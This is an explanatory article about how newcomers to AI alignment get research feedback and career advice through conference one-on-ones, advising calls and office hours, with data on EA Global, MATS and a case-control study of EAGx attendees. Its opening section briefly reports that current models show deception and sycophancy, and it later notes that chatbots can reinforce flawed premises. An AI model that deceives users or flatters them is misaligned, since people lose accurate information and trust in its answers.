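# Conference one-on-ones, office hours and career advising for aspiring alignment researchers

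## Two kinds of help a newcomer may want from a conversation

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues examine whether advanced systems "reliably follow intended goals" in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute. Today's models already fail at this in small ways. Chen, Wen and Kirchner list deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the failures that public benchmarks can measure in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

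Most scientists learn their trade under a supervisor or in a team. Many people who want to work on alignment have neither, and they book one-on-one conversations instead. These usually last between 20 minutes and an hour and take three main forms. In a conference meeting, two attendees arrange to talk privately during an event such as EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In an advising call, an adviser, for instance at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses someone's plans by video and may introduce them to others. An office hour is time that a researcher or organisation publicly sets aside for anyone, or anyone in a stated group, to book or drop in.

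### Why people who learn alone get little feedback

Colleagues comment on each other's work without arranging to, through ongoing, casual talk at lunch or in the lab about ideas, progress and doubts. Lorenz calls this "incidental feedback" in an early-2020s post on enabling more feedback for AI safety researchers. Independent researchers lack it, as do some academics, depending on who else is in the lab. They can still circulate drafts, write blog posts, send messages or schedule video calls, but Lorenz describes these routes as hard to find and intimidating. These exchanges also tend to follow a fixed pattern in which one person provides context and the other gives a judgment, which leaves little room to explore an idea in depth. Unless the calls recur, the two people never get to know each other well enough for the discussion to improve.

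Lorenz's remedy was a group event of about 90 minutes at which a host briefly presented work and everyone then discussed it, ideally with the same people coming back each time. It was hard to persuade people with a working knowledge of the field to attend. One participant in the first event complained of having "too little contact with AI safety people", while another could not spare the time to come regularly. One event proves little, but *The leaky AI safety pipeline*, a more recent account by an independent researcher who needed eight months to get a first AI security paper into a 2026 workshop, describes a similar problem. The researcher found that working alone biases a person's thinking and that chatbots can make this worse by reinforcing flawed premises. The researcher had roughly a dozen friends who had taken introductory courses from the training organisation BlueDot. Very few went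 on to publish peer-reviewed technical work, and those who gave up blamed a lack of mentorship and guidance. The researcher guesses that explaining one's thinking to a committed collaborator supplies about 80% of the calibration a mentor would give. If that is roughly right, newcomers can get much of their help from peers and save experts' limited time for what peers cannot judge.

Experts are scarce by most accounts. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors. He concluded that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise, that each senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before quality drops, and that employers therefore prefer people who need little supervision. Meanwhile, the number of juniors keeps growing. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek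 (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, although many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Many more researchers offer to mentor than MATS, the best-known programme, takes on, so a lack of volunteers does not fully explain the shortage. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a forum comment from the MATS side, the programme accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Some of those it turns away could presumably still give a newcomer a useful half-hour on a small project.

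### Research feedback and career advice

Newcomers come to these conversations for research feedback and for career advice. Research feedback is a judgement on whether a piece of research asks a worthwhile question, uses a sound method and supports its conclusion. Career advice is help choosing which role, programme, skill or employer to try next. AI Safety Support, the group for which Lorenz wrote, offered the two separately as early as 2020. It offered newcomers calls that would give them "a better map of the career landscape", and it ran discussion days, twice in most months, for people who wanted comments on ongoing research.

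The distinction between the two kinds of help matters for a learner like Ruth, an invented software engineer who studies interpretability. Researchers in this field try to work out from a model's internal computations how it produces its answers. In the evenings, Ruth has replicated a small published result that a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) seem to account for how a small language model completes acronyms. She also has a job offer from a company outside the field. She brings two questions to a half-hour meeting. She needs research feedback on "Is my result real, and what should I test next?" and career advice on "Should I take the job or apply for a research programme?"

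### "Is my result real, and what should I test next?"

To answer the first half, an adviser must know how interpretability results go wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scans found regions "predictive" of social emotions. Similarly, several common interpretability methods, including causal analysis, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random, untrained weights. A specialist would therefore ask Ruth whether she had run her analysis on an untrained copy of the model, and whether randomly chosen heads did as well as hers. More generally, the paper recommends that researchers test a finding against explicit alternative hypotheses and state how uncertain it is.

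The adviser may also need to open the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) examined interpretability studies carried out by AI agents and found that attempts to re-run them often failed because of missing packages or mismatches in the shape of the model's internal data. One study, like Ruth's, concerned acronyms. The replication found an overlapping set of components, but their score for how well they matched the model was 0.72, compared with 0.66 in the original, and the gap appeared in all three evaluation runs. Human learners will not necessarily fail at the same rate. But nobody could detect such a discrepancy from a spoken summary, which is all Ruth's adviser will have unless she sends the work ahead.

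Deciding what to test next is harder still, because it requires a judgement about research that does not yet exist. To measure how far experienced people share such judgements, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten safety researchers with between six months and four years in the field to score research proposals written by an AI model. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not measurably increase agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all levels of confidence, but agreement was 68% among revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the text.

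Baig and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for solo scoring of fifteen proposals, or six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion. A busy researcher might spend about six minutes on a stranger's plan. Ruth's project may be easier to judge than a machine-written proposal, since she has results to show and can answer questions. Even so, one expert's quick opinion on her next experiment is weak evidence, so she would do well to ask how confident the expert is and to show the plan to a second person.

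Good feedback also tends to require a follow-up conversation. If the adviser tells Ruth to try the untrained model, the interesting discussion comes after she has tried it. Programmes allow for this by setting aside mentor time each week. MATS's *Summer 2025* page tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, or at least 24 times Ruth's half-hour over a twelve-week summer. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, asks mentors for two to ten hours a week over three months.

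### "Should I take the job or apply for a research programme?"

An adviser can help with this question without understanding attention heads, but needs facts that go out of date quickly. MATS currently offers fellows a stipend of $19,200, $24,000 of computing and free housing, and its applications for winter 2027 have closed. Anthropic takes applications to its fellowship on a rolling basis, but the deadline for the January cohort was 18 October. If Ruth asks in December 2026, she has missed both intakes, and an adviser working from last year's notes might tell her to turn down the job for a programme she cannot join for months.

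The adviser should also know how much time an application takes and how likely it is to succeed. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records an unsuccessful MATS application that took 22 hours, 13 of them spent on forms for particular mentors. MATS also required two references. Pivotal, another fellowship, estimates that programmes like its own accept between 1% and 5% of applicants, and argues that such figures should not be the main factor in a person's decision. Pivotal has an interest in attracting applicants, but its argument is sound within limits, because Ruth can apply in the evenings without giving up her job. She can probably do both of the things she has framed as a choice, and will face the real decision only if a programme accepts her.

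How much the job would help depends on where she wants to end up. Teichman's interviewees gave most weight to having worked directly with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, and a job outside the field can rarely provide either. But he also found that roles turning safety research into working products at frontier AI companies require senior software engineering skills, which people usually learn over years in industry, so the job could prepare her well for those roles.

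The rest of the answer has to come from Ruth. It depends on how long she could live on her savings, whether she needs a visa or supports a family, and whether the company would let her start later or take three months' leave. A career adviser spends much of a call asking about these details, and an expert in interpretability who skips them may give confident advice that she cannot follow.

### Questions that need both

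Some questions seem to call for one kind of help but require both. The most common is "Am I good enough?" To answer it, someone must judge Ruth's work and also know what level employers and programmes require. She can learn little from rejections. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews with experienced career-changers, organisation leaders and talent specialists, reports that candidates often get little or no feedback and often can't tell a gap in their skills from bad timing or a badly presented application.

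Even a detailed selection process predicts performance poorly. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis, compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave to fellows. The application materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort, and a coding test that predicted admission did not predict the ratings. Only admitted fellows have ratings, and they are more alike than the full applicant pool, which lowers these figures. Still, a rejection from MATS would be poor evidence of Ruth's ability, as would reassurance from an adviser who has not read her work.

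The question "Which problem should I work on?" mixes research and career advice in a different way. An important problem may still be wrong for Ruth if nobody she can reach would supervise it or if it needs more computing than she can afford. Sci Steps, a mentoring scheme for early-career scientists, puts choosing a research direction under the same heading as career transitions, and in practice the two are hard to separate. Ruth will get further if she splits the question herself, asking an interpretability researcher which follow-up experiments would teach people something new and a career adviser which of those topics have mentors and funding.

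### What a conversation changes

To judge whether any of this helps, an evaluator needs to know the conversation's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose that 100 people have an advising call and 30 of them apply to a research programme within six months, but 24 of the 100 would have applied anyway. The counterfactual effect of the calls is then six extra applications, not 30. The service can count the 30 applications, but nobody can observe how many people would have applied without a call, so an evaluator has to estimate that number, ideally from similar people who did not get one.

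Participants can therefore do well even if a programme had little effect on them. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but it picks about 120 people from some 2,200 applicants, and many of those it picks might have found such work anyway. Asking participants whether a conversation helped does not settle the matter either, because they can only guess what they would have done without it.

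Research feedback often saves time. An adviser may spot a flaw in Ruth's experiment a month before she would have found it herself. If she would never have found it, the conversation keeps a false result out of her write-up. Feedback can also do harm, for example when a hasty verdict persuades her to abandon a sound project.

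## One-on-one meetings at EA Global

EA Global conferences last two or three days, and many people go mainly to talk privately with other attendees. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has run them since 2015, lately three a year. The London conference of June 2025 drew 1,596 people, more than any before it. In *A reflection on EA Global London*, Harling (2025) wrote that they probably held over 10,000 meetings. If each meeting was between two people, the average attendee had about a dozen.

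Attendance has recovered after two years of decline. In *CEA is growing again*, Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) counted 2,943 different people at the 2025 conferences, up from 2,294 in 2024. They attributed much of the increase to a move from Boston to New York and more email promotion. CEA wanted its programmes to grow by another 10–15% in 2026.

Attendees work on many problems besides AI, and CEA sets no target for the number from each field. At the London conference in May 2026, a group from MIT FutureTech (2026) met people from the World Bank, the research group Epoch and the UK's AI Security Institute. A newcomer to alignment therefore has to search the attendee list for the few dozen people who could help.

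### Who gets in and what it costs

Applicants fill out a short form about their work or plans, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) aims to answer within two weeks. One staff member reads each application and passes borderline cases to one or two colleagues. According to its post about how it decides, CEA mainly looks for applicants who understand the core ideas of effective altruism and are in a position to make progress in a career guided by those ideas or to help others do so.

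So skill in alignment research is not always enough, although staff care less about the first criterion when someone has long experience in a relevant field. They may reject an applicant who writes only "I plan to start an AI safety organisation", without details or evidence of experience. Ruth, the software engineer with the acronym result, would do better to describe her replication and explain how she is choosing between a job and a research programme. Staff do not mark applicants down for being uncertain if they explain their reasoning.

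CEA approved 84% of applications in 2024, compared with 76% in both 2022 and 2023 and 68% in 2019. When a reader of these figures asked why CEA did not admit everyone, staff replied that many more unsuitable people would then apply, chance conversations over lunch would get worse, and senior professionals might stop coming. Losing senior professionals would matter most to newcomers, who come largely to meet them.

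A standard ticket costs $500, but students and people looking for work can ask for a free one, and CEA pays for some attendees' travel. In 2024, CEA turned down roughly 540 applications, and 216 people gave up their places because they could not afford to go. After CEA declined to fund their travel, 360 people did not attend the Bay Area or London conferences, though some may have had other reasons.

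Tickets cover only a small part of what the conferences cost. CEA spent about $2,000 per attendee in 2022 and 2023 and about $1,600 in 2024, when income from attendees reduced the net cost to about $1,300. For London 2025, the net cost was about $850 per attendee. Dividing that conference's total net cost by 10,000 meetings gives about $135 per meeting, even when attributing the whole cost to the meetings and none to the talks. This estimate excludes attendees' travel costs and time.

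Timing may be a bigger obstacle for someone with a decision to make. The most recent conference took place in New York on the October dates Harling announced in *RobertHarling's Quick takes*, and the next two are in San Francisco on 19–21 March 2027 and London on 28–30 May. If an employer wants Ruth's answer in December, she will have to decide before either conference.

Ruth might find something sooner among the regional EAGx conferences, which are smaller and cheaper and which local organisers run for a broader audience. *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* (Herbert, 2026) reported 517 attendees at a cost of €387 each. CEA also supports one-day EA Summits, but most people there are new to effective altruism, so she is unlikely to find anyone who could check her experiment.

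### Booking a meeting

One to two weeks before the conference, attendees get access to its page on Swapcard, an event app. Each person writes a profile covering what they do, what they would like to discuss and what they can help others with. To request a meeting, an attendee picks someone from the directory and proposes a time and a meeting point. The other person can accept, decline or ignore the request.

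A pending request blocks that time in the sender's calendar, so an unanswered one can keep them from meeting someone else. Darnell (2025), in *Avoiding some 1:1 Pitfalls at EA Global/x*, quotes an attendee who got no answer to at least a dozen requests. Darnell, who works on CEA's community health team, asks people to decline promptly so that others can use the time. A newcomer who has heard nothing by the day before is better off cancelling the request and offering the slot to someone else. Popular people's calendars also fill early. One attendee and a more senior researcher in the same field both wanted to meet at a London conference, but they exchanged messages throughout it without finding a free half-hour. They spoke by video a couple of weeks later.

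A meeting usually lasts about 25 minutes. In their guide for attendees of the spring 2022 conferences, Kuhan and AW recommend spending three to eight hours a day in one-on-ones, which would be six to sixteen half-hour slots.

Attendees can also talk to people without booking. At speed meetings, they talk to a series of strangers for a few minutes each. Organisers have used this format for the largest fields, including AI safety. At some other meetups, people sit around tables and change places every 10 to 15 minutes. London 2025 also had office hours and booths, including one for the career service Successif. The app has a jobs board. CEA suggests that first-timers volunteer if they do not expect a full calendar. Volunteers work a shift of four to six hours each day and get to know the organisers and one another.

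### What newcomers are told to do

Kuhan and AW advise attendees to write down their biggest uncertainties before the conference and look for people who could resolve them, including people likely to disagree with each other. Because time is short, they suggest sending questions or a document ahead. Before London 2025, attendees could also use the *EAG London '25 coordination thread* (2025) to post their goals and opinions they wanted others to challenge. *Let's optimize our EAG experience together*, a San Francisco meetup, offered help with Swapcard profiles and let people practise a 30-second pitch for a job or project. Such a pitch may be enough to interest an employer, but a researcher would need to see the person's work.

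The guide recommends starting the meeting by agreeing on what would make it worthwhile. It also helps to take notes, since someone with twenty meetings will not remember them all, and to turn vague intentions into tasks with dates. For example, "I want to think more about my career" might become a plan to finish the 80,000 Hours career guide by next weekend and apply for an advising call within three days. After the meeting, each person should send what they promised, and anyone offering an introduction should first check that the third person is willing.

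Many people fail to follow up after their meetings. In *Jeremy Perret's Shortform*, Perret describes scheduling about a dozen meetings at a 2024 conference in Utrecht and staying in touch with none of the people afterwards. In London the next year, Perret looked for people who offered a definite reason to talk again, such as an unanswered question or a possible joint project. This produced several contacts, including a potential project partner. Perret also stopped at the Successif booth for a push to apply for career advice, but had still not applied when writing about it later, though a friend had set a reminder to check.

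### Advice is easier to get than comments on research

Newcomers mostly report getting advice, an introduction or a job lead. In London, after a speed-networking session, one student got a 20-minute overview of technical alignment research from Perret, who gives it from memory when people ask what they could work on. Perret had taught introductory AI safety courses but warns readers that the overview comes from "just a guy with takes". It could help a student choose what to read next, but it didn't assess the student's own work.

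Sometimes the more experienced person makes contact first. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025), Frances Lorenz, who now works on the conferences, recalls arriving in London in 2021 with no idea what to do. Sawyer Bernath, who ran the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, saw that Lorenz was trying AI safety community building and wrote to offer advice.

Conversations have also led to jobs. At the Bay Area conference in 2024, one attendee met the research manager of an AI safety fellowship, applied and became a fellow. Another talked to people from AI safety organisations, applied for several posts and was eventually offered the job of chief operating officer at a small one. CEA picked these stories as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Competition is also considerable. Jim, who describes his career change in *From Comfort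 Zone to Frontiers of Impact*, noticed that many other people at EA Global seemed to be looking for jobs.

These accounts less often mention comments on a specific piece of work. In London in 2024, someone at a think tank who was working on a consultation about the EU's AI Act got useful comments on their plans from people at AI companies and at the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo. But that person already worked in the field and had a definite plan.

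Ruth could try something similar at a conference, where she could speak to several people over a weekend instead of just one on a call. Since the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study often disagreed, she could show the same result to three or four interpretability researchers separately and see which objections come up more than once. She would have to book the meetings early and send her work beforehand, because 25 minutes is too short to explain an experiment from scratch and then discuss it.

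### The dispute over packed schedules

After the New York conference in October 2025, one regular attendee argued that people book far too many meetings. The attendee's friends commonly had 10 to 15 a day, compared with none to five at other conferences. About five would be less tiring, and if people arranged half of them after arriving, they could use what they learned in early conversations to choose the later ones. Someone could then come up with a project, find a collaborator and talk to a funder in the same weekend.

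Harling's estimate suggests that these friends were unusual. A dozen meetings per person over a weekend is already close to five a day. The estimate is a rough minimum, but only a minority of attendees seem to have exhausting schedules. That minority probably includes many of the experts newcomers most want to see.

One of those experts complained that many people ask the same questions and that there is never time to meet everyone. This expert sometimes held video calls afterwards with three or five people at once. A commenter on Kuhan and AW's guide also preferred groups, and found two hours with four people who had something in common much more rewarding than four separate half-hours. In a group, nobody has to repeat what they know, and everyone can see how the others' views relate.

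If the most sought-after attendees spend the whole weekend in booked one-on-ones, they miss the open sessions, and newcomers who rely on those sessions will mostly meet each other. Organisers have tried setting aside areas for spontaneous conversation, but people hold one-on-ones there anyway. At EAGx Prague in 2022, the organisers stopped offering Swapcard slots for part of the time. Attendees could still arrange to meet, but the small extra effort was enough to stop them from filling the day.

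Unplanned conversation works for some people. In *Reflections on The Curve*, Second Thoughts' collection of impressions from a 2025 AI conference of about 350 people, contributors described valuable insights and relationships they could not have predicted. Helen Toner, who leads a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, remembered holding two conversations at once beside a firepit. But Toner is well known in AI policy, and a stranger might find it harder to join in.

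CEA's staff defend the meetings mainly with attendee feedback. In surveys, attendees consistently rate one-on-ones among the most valuable parts of the conference, and 523 people rated their likelihood of recommending London 2025 at 9.07 out of 10 on average. That rating covers the whole event, and two-thirds of attendees did not give one. One organiser acknowledged that the team does not track what group conversations achieve, so the surveys cannot show that one-on-ones are better than group conversations. The organiser also worried that switching off meeting slots would upset some attendees, and pointed out that about a quarter of the team's time already goes into talks, workshops and meetups.

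A better argument for one-on-ones is that they help people who know nobody meet others. Walking up to two strangers is awkward when they may be in a private meeting. One attendee who had previously booked full schedules held only seven meetings in New York in 2025. The weekend was more relaxed but produced fewer new contacts and fewer ideas to act on, and the attendee thought a first conference without booked meetings would have been bewildering.

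Kuhan and AW guess that the best one-on-ones matter more than 100 times as much as the typical one. If the value is even close to that uneven, a newcomer should meet a fair number of people and keep some time free for a second conversation with whoever was most useful.

Ruth's two questions also suit different formats. She would probably rather discuss her savings and her visa in private, but it could be useful for her to hear several interpretability researchers argue about her result. Swapcard allows up to 24 people in one meeting. If she books one person first and then adds the others, the app shows whether they are free.

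### When a meeting goes badly

In 2024 Darnell noticed a slight rise in reports of one-on-ones that left people feeling unwelcome or disrespected. The number was small, and an early look at feedback from the 2025 Bay Area conference suggested the rise had not continued. Darnell adds that someone on the community health team hears more of these stories than most people.

Some complaints were about inattention, and one person described a mentor who was condescending and used her phone during the conversation. Others felt pushed towards a different career instead of being given information. A few reported unnecessary touching or requests for meetings that turned out to be romantic approaches, which CEA's code of conduct forbids. One attendee received criticism that was "mostly useful" but so aggressive that they needed about half an hour to recover.

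Darnell asks experienced attendees to be honest about being tired and to postpone a meeting if they cannot concentrate. They should ask questions before giving advice, since the other person knows far more about their own circumstances, and make clear that any criticism is of the plan and not the person. Too much encouragement can also do harm by leading someone to spend many hours on a funding proposal that has no chance. Experts who tend to lose patience with beginners should consider declining to meet them.

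Darnell is less sure about this last piece of advice, because people who don't get a meeting rarely complain. Darnell would favour an expert taking ten meetings while slightly tired over six at their best, as more people would get help. But six might be better if the extra four made the expert far too harsh. Junior people can take a few dismissive conversations as rejection by the whole movement, when the experts may just have been tired by Sunday afternoon.

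### Smaller events for AI safety

At a workshop devoted to AI safety, newcomers don't have to search for relevant people among other professionals, but getting in can be harder. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim recalls being surprised by how selective the London Alignment Workshop was in March 2026. FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran it, asked applicants to summarise their experience and their interest in alignment.

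Conversations can drift towards careers even there. At another AI safety workshop that month, edwardf8 (2026) talked at length with David Bau, a professor who runs an interpretability lab. Bau advised starting a PhD only if one has something one feels a need to teach others. A conversation with Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was about criticising AI companies without condemning the people who work for them. Bau would have been an excellent person for Ruth to ask about attention heads, but she would have needed to bring her result and a specific question about it.

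## Follow-up studies of people who attended EA conferences

Organisers of EA conferences have mostly judged the events' effects by surveying attendees. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, people at EA Global have reported more than 155,000 meaningful connections since 2018, or eight to nine per attendee, and have rated the conference as five to six times more valuable than the best alternative use of their time. That comparison is a guess, and people who enjoyed the conference may be more willing to fill out a survey. Surveying attendees again months later, or comparing them with people who did not attend, is more informative.

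### What attendees report months later

In early 2023, CEA surveyed about 500 people who had attended an EAGx conference or a smaller event that it had funded. They answered three to eight months after the event, late enough for some of the plans they had made there to have failed. However, CEA's staff find that people asked after several months don't really remember their conversations.

CEA asked attendees how many new connections they had made, how these had been valuable and what else they had got from the event. OllieRodriguez (2023), in *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?*, sorted the answers into eleven categories with an assistant's help. New connections were the largest category, ahead of learning about career options and learning about the causes the movement works on. When OllieRodriguez merged related categories, learning overtook connections, even though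 one question had prompted people to write about connections. The merger favoured learning because it combined three common answers: career options, causes and interesting sessions.

Most of this learning is closer to career advice than to research feedback. None of the eleven categories covers comments on an attendee's own work. Some people may have received such comments and described them as a valuable connection, but the comments would probably have had their own category if many people had mentioned them.

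OllieRodriguez still leaned towards telling organisers to focus on connections, because people can read about careers and causes online but have few other chances to meet. Ruth, for example, can look up fellowship deadlines at home, but not which interpretability researchers would be willing to answer a message from her. In the same survey, EAGx attendees reported meeting an average of about seven new people they would feel comfortable asking for a favour, and thought that about three of those people might help them find a job, a collaborator or some other way to do useful work.

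### Recommendations and influences

Attendees' willingness to recommend a conference is hard to interpret. SEADS, a Swiss group of data analysts from the EA movement, examined CEA's post-event surveys to see which answers were associated with a high recommendation score. It described the data as covering 2016 to 2020, but excluded the first two years because the surveys had been too different.

At the London conferences of 2018 and 2019 and three EAGx conferences in 2019, the best predictors of recommendation scores were answers about community, such as whether people felt welcome and how many new people they had met. Answers about talks and food were weaker predictors. Content mattered more at an online conference that CEA organised at short notice in March 2020. Even the best predictors were weak, and the models explained only 13% to 21% of the variation in recommendation scores. Overall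 satisfaction depended more on content and logistics and did not correlate well with recommendation scores, which surprised CEA.

The link between feeling welcome and recommending an event may not be causal either. Someone who enjoyed the weekend for other reasons might remember everyone as friendlier. So the high average rating for London 2025 is good evidence that attendees liked the conference, but not that it changed what they did afterwards.

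The EA Survey asks people across the movement, not only conference attendees, what has helped them. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports the 2024 edition's results on causes, from about 1,850 respondents. That edition also asked what had most improved people's ability to have a positive impact over the past year, and respondents could choose several answers. Personal contact with others in the movement came first, at 42%, followed by 80,000 Hours (including its website, podcast and job board) at 34% and the two conference series at 23%. Only 7% of highly engaged respondents and 3% of the others chose 80,000 Hours' one-on-one career calls, though far fewer people have had a call than have visited the website.

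Conferences seem to matter most to people who are already involved. Among highly engaged respondents, 36% named EA Global or EAGx as an important influence. People who had joined recently named EA Global less often than those who had joined earlier, and the 80,000 Hours website and calls more often. Fewer newcomers may have attended a conference, so this doesn't necessarily mean that conferences help them less. David Moss, one of the survey's researchers, commented on OllieRodriguez's post that in earlier data the number of people who credited an influence correlated strongly (0.8) with the number who had come across it. A popular website can therefore outrank a conference even if it does less for each person it reaches.

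### A comparison with people who did not attend

All of these surveys rely on respondents to judge what a conference did for them. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) tried to avoid this in *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes*. They asked attendees of EAGxAustralia 2023, a conference in Melbourne, what they had recently done and what they believed, rather than asking about the conference. They did this once around the time of the conference and again about six months later, and put the same questions to people who had not gone. Fodor and Tidmarsh were on the conference's organising committee, so they had some reason to hope for a good result.

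They compared the groups using difference-in-differences. Suppose attendees went to an average of six EA events in the half-year before a conference and eight in the half-year after, while the non-attendees' average rose from three to four. The attendees' average rose by two and the other group's by one, so the estimated effect of the conference is one extra event. Comparing the groups only after the conference would give a difference of four events, but the groups already differed by three before it. The method assumes that without the conference, the attendees' average would also have risen by one.

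Before the conference opened, Fodor and Tidmarsh invited about 300 accepted applicants to complete the first survey. They recruited the comparison group in October and November through a mailing list, Facebook groups and personal invitations, and also wrote to people who had been accepted but did not come. From March to May 2024, they sent everyone the second survey, followed by reminders and a personal message. Those who completed it received a custom sticker and could direct a donation of 50 Australian dollars to a charity. About 42% of each group dropped out, which left 38 attendees (about 15% of everyone at the conference) and 40 non-attendees.

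The survey had 20 numerical questions. They covered how many EA events people had attended, how many people in the movement they knew well enough to ask a favour, their donations, and how important EA principles were in their lives. People also rated how much priority various causes deserved. They reported how recently they had done things such as reading an EA book, volunteering, or applying for a grant or a job at an EA organisation, on a scale from 0 for "never" to 5 for "one day or less".

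On 19 of the 20 measures, both groups barely changed, and their changes did not differ significantly. Fodor and Tidmarsh concluded that for most measures they could rule out effects larger than about 20%. They also asked people to describe their plans for improving the world. The answers could have shown whether the conference had changed anyone's career plans, but Fodor and Tidmarsh found no consistent pattern in them and did not analyse them further.

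### The difference in donations

Donations were the exception. On average, attendees gave 43 Australian dollars more in the second half-year than in the first, while non-attendees gave 1,263 dollars less, a gap of 1,306 dollars. If the conference had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004).

Fodor and Tidmarsh nevertheless think the result is spurious. The question covered the previous six months, and many Australians give once a year, shortly before the tax year ends in June. Someone who made a large gift in June would report it in the first survey and nothing in the second. One non-attendee mentioned giving only once a year, and two other large donors in that group reported no donations at follow-up. Without these donors, the gap shrinks to 341 dollars and is no longer significant (p = 0.09).

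Their explanation is convincing, since missing one conference seems unlikely to make people halve their donations. The number of comparisons also matters. If a study tests 20 independent measures and there is no real effect on any of them, there is roughly an 8% chance that at least one will have a p-value of 0.004 or lower.

### Were the groups too different to compare?

One of several objections readers raised to the study was that the two groups differed from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 EA events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for non-attendees, and knew 12.9 people they could ask for a favour, compared with 4.9. They had also applied for jobs and grants much more recently but donated about a third as much. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect that the attendees included more students and the comparison group more established professionals, but they did not ask about age.

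They replied that difference-in-differences requires only that the groups would have changed in the same way without the conference, not that they start at the same level. This is correct, but students and professionals may well change differently. A student may finish a degree and move away from a local group within six months, while a professional's habits stay much the same. If attendees were about to become less involved and the conference prevented it, the study would show no effect.

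Fodor and Tidmarsh regard a version of this problem as the most serious. People may be most likely to attend a conference when they are unusually involved in the movement, then drift back towards their normal level. In that case, a conference that kept their involvement steady would be having a positive effect. One critic argued that in a movement that is not growing, the most involved people must on average become less involved, so nobody should expect attendees' scores to rise. Fodor and Tidmarsh answered that if a conference keeps people motivated, its effect should be strongest in the months right after it and fade before the next one, so the survey should have detected a difference between those periods.

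The critic was not persuaded, because the benefits might be spread evenly over years. This seems plausible for people who attend every year, as many in Australia try to do, since their answers in September 2023 would already reflect the effects of earlier conferences. The study might have found larger effects among people attending for the first time, and two readers recalled that their first EAGx had affected them much more than later ones. Fodor and Tidmarsh had considered separating out first-timers, but thought they would be getting more involved anyway, so the conference's contribution would be hard to isolate.

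### Could 78 people show an effect?

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will find a significant result if there is an effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. Willem Sleegers, who works on the EA Survey, built a calculator to estimate the power of the Australian study. With groups of 40 and 38 people, the study would have a 22.8% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points on the scales it used. Reaching 80% would take around 200 people in each group.

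An effect as small as 0.2 points could mean that one attendee in five moved up a whole step, for example from having last volunteered a few weeks ago to having done so within the past week. The power estimate is approximate because Sleegers did not have the study's data. Correcting for dropout or for the number of tests would probably lower it further.

Fodor and Tidmarsh argued that the survey was sensitive enough to detect clear differences between the groups at the start. A critic responded that a difference between students and professionals is likely to be much larger than any effect of a weekend conference. Fodor and Tidmarsh accepted that the study could miss small effects, but maintained that the same design would detect them with more participants. The null result is therefore reasonable evidence against a large average effect on these measures, but only weak evidence against a modest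 one.

A larger study would be affordable. Fodor and Tidmarsh estimate that theirs cost roughly 10,000 Australian dollars, including labour. At the same cost per person, a study of 400 people would cost about 50,000 Australian dollars, while CEA spends several million dollars a year on conferences.

### Did the survey ask about the right things?

Most of the questions measured how involved people were in the EA movement, which is a poor guide to whether their work had become more useful. One reader had been donating half their income, helping to run a local group and volunteering at conferences, and then switched to working on biosecurity. They estimated that this greatly increased their impact without requiring more time on the movement. Another reader, who had attended the conference, added that some people are already as involved as their money, health or family allows, so their scores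 cannot rise much, whatever they learn.

Ruth could have an excellent conference without changing any of her survey answers. For example, an interpretability researcher might persuade her to run her analysis on an untrained model, and she might find that her result was an artefact. If she applied for a job at an EA organisation, her answer to one question would change, but the survey had no question about whether anyone had been hired.

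Fodor and Tidmarsh replied that fewer people finish a survey with each question added, and that written answers are hard to quantify. They were open to asking people what connections and opportunities they had found in the past six months. They also suggested recording attendees' plans soon after a conference and checking later whether they had carried them out. This follow-up would work well for someone like Ruth, who might leave with a plan to apply for a fellowship by a certain date.

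### Do a few attendees get most of the value?

The average may also hide large effects on a small number of people. If one attendee in ten, or about four of the 38 respondents, moved up two steps on a scale and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.2 points, an effect the study would usually miss.

CEA's survey of 500 attendees offers some support for this idea. CEA scored each written answer by the value of what had happened, giving 1 point for meeting someone who made an opportunity seem more worth taking, 20 for getting a job and 50 for starting a project. At each event, the three highest-scoring answers accounted for between 20% and 55% of the total. One attendee of EAGxSingapore said that without the conference they would never have received funding for independent alignment research or had the courage to apply to MATS, which accepted them. But a scale from 1 to 50 is bound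 to make a few answers dominate the total, and the scores depend on attendees' own accounts of what would have happened otherwise.

Fodor and Tidmarsh accept that a few people may benefit greatly, but insist that this should not distract from the lack of evidence that most attendees changed. Both could be true, so the practical advice for a newcomer would be to go, but not to expect much from any single conference.

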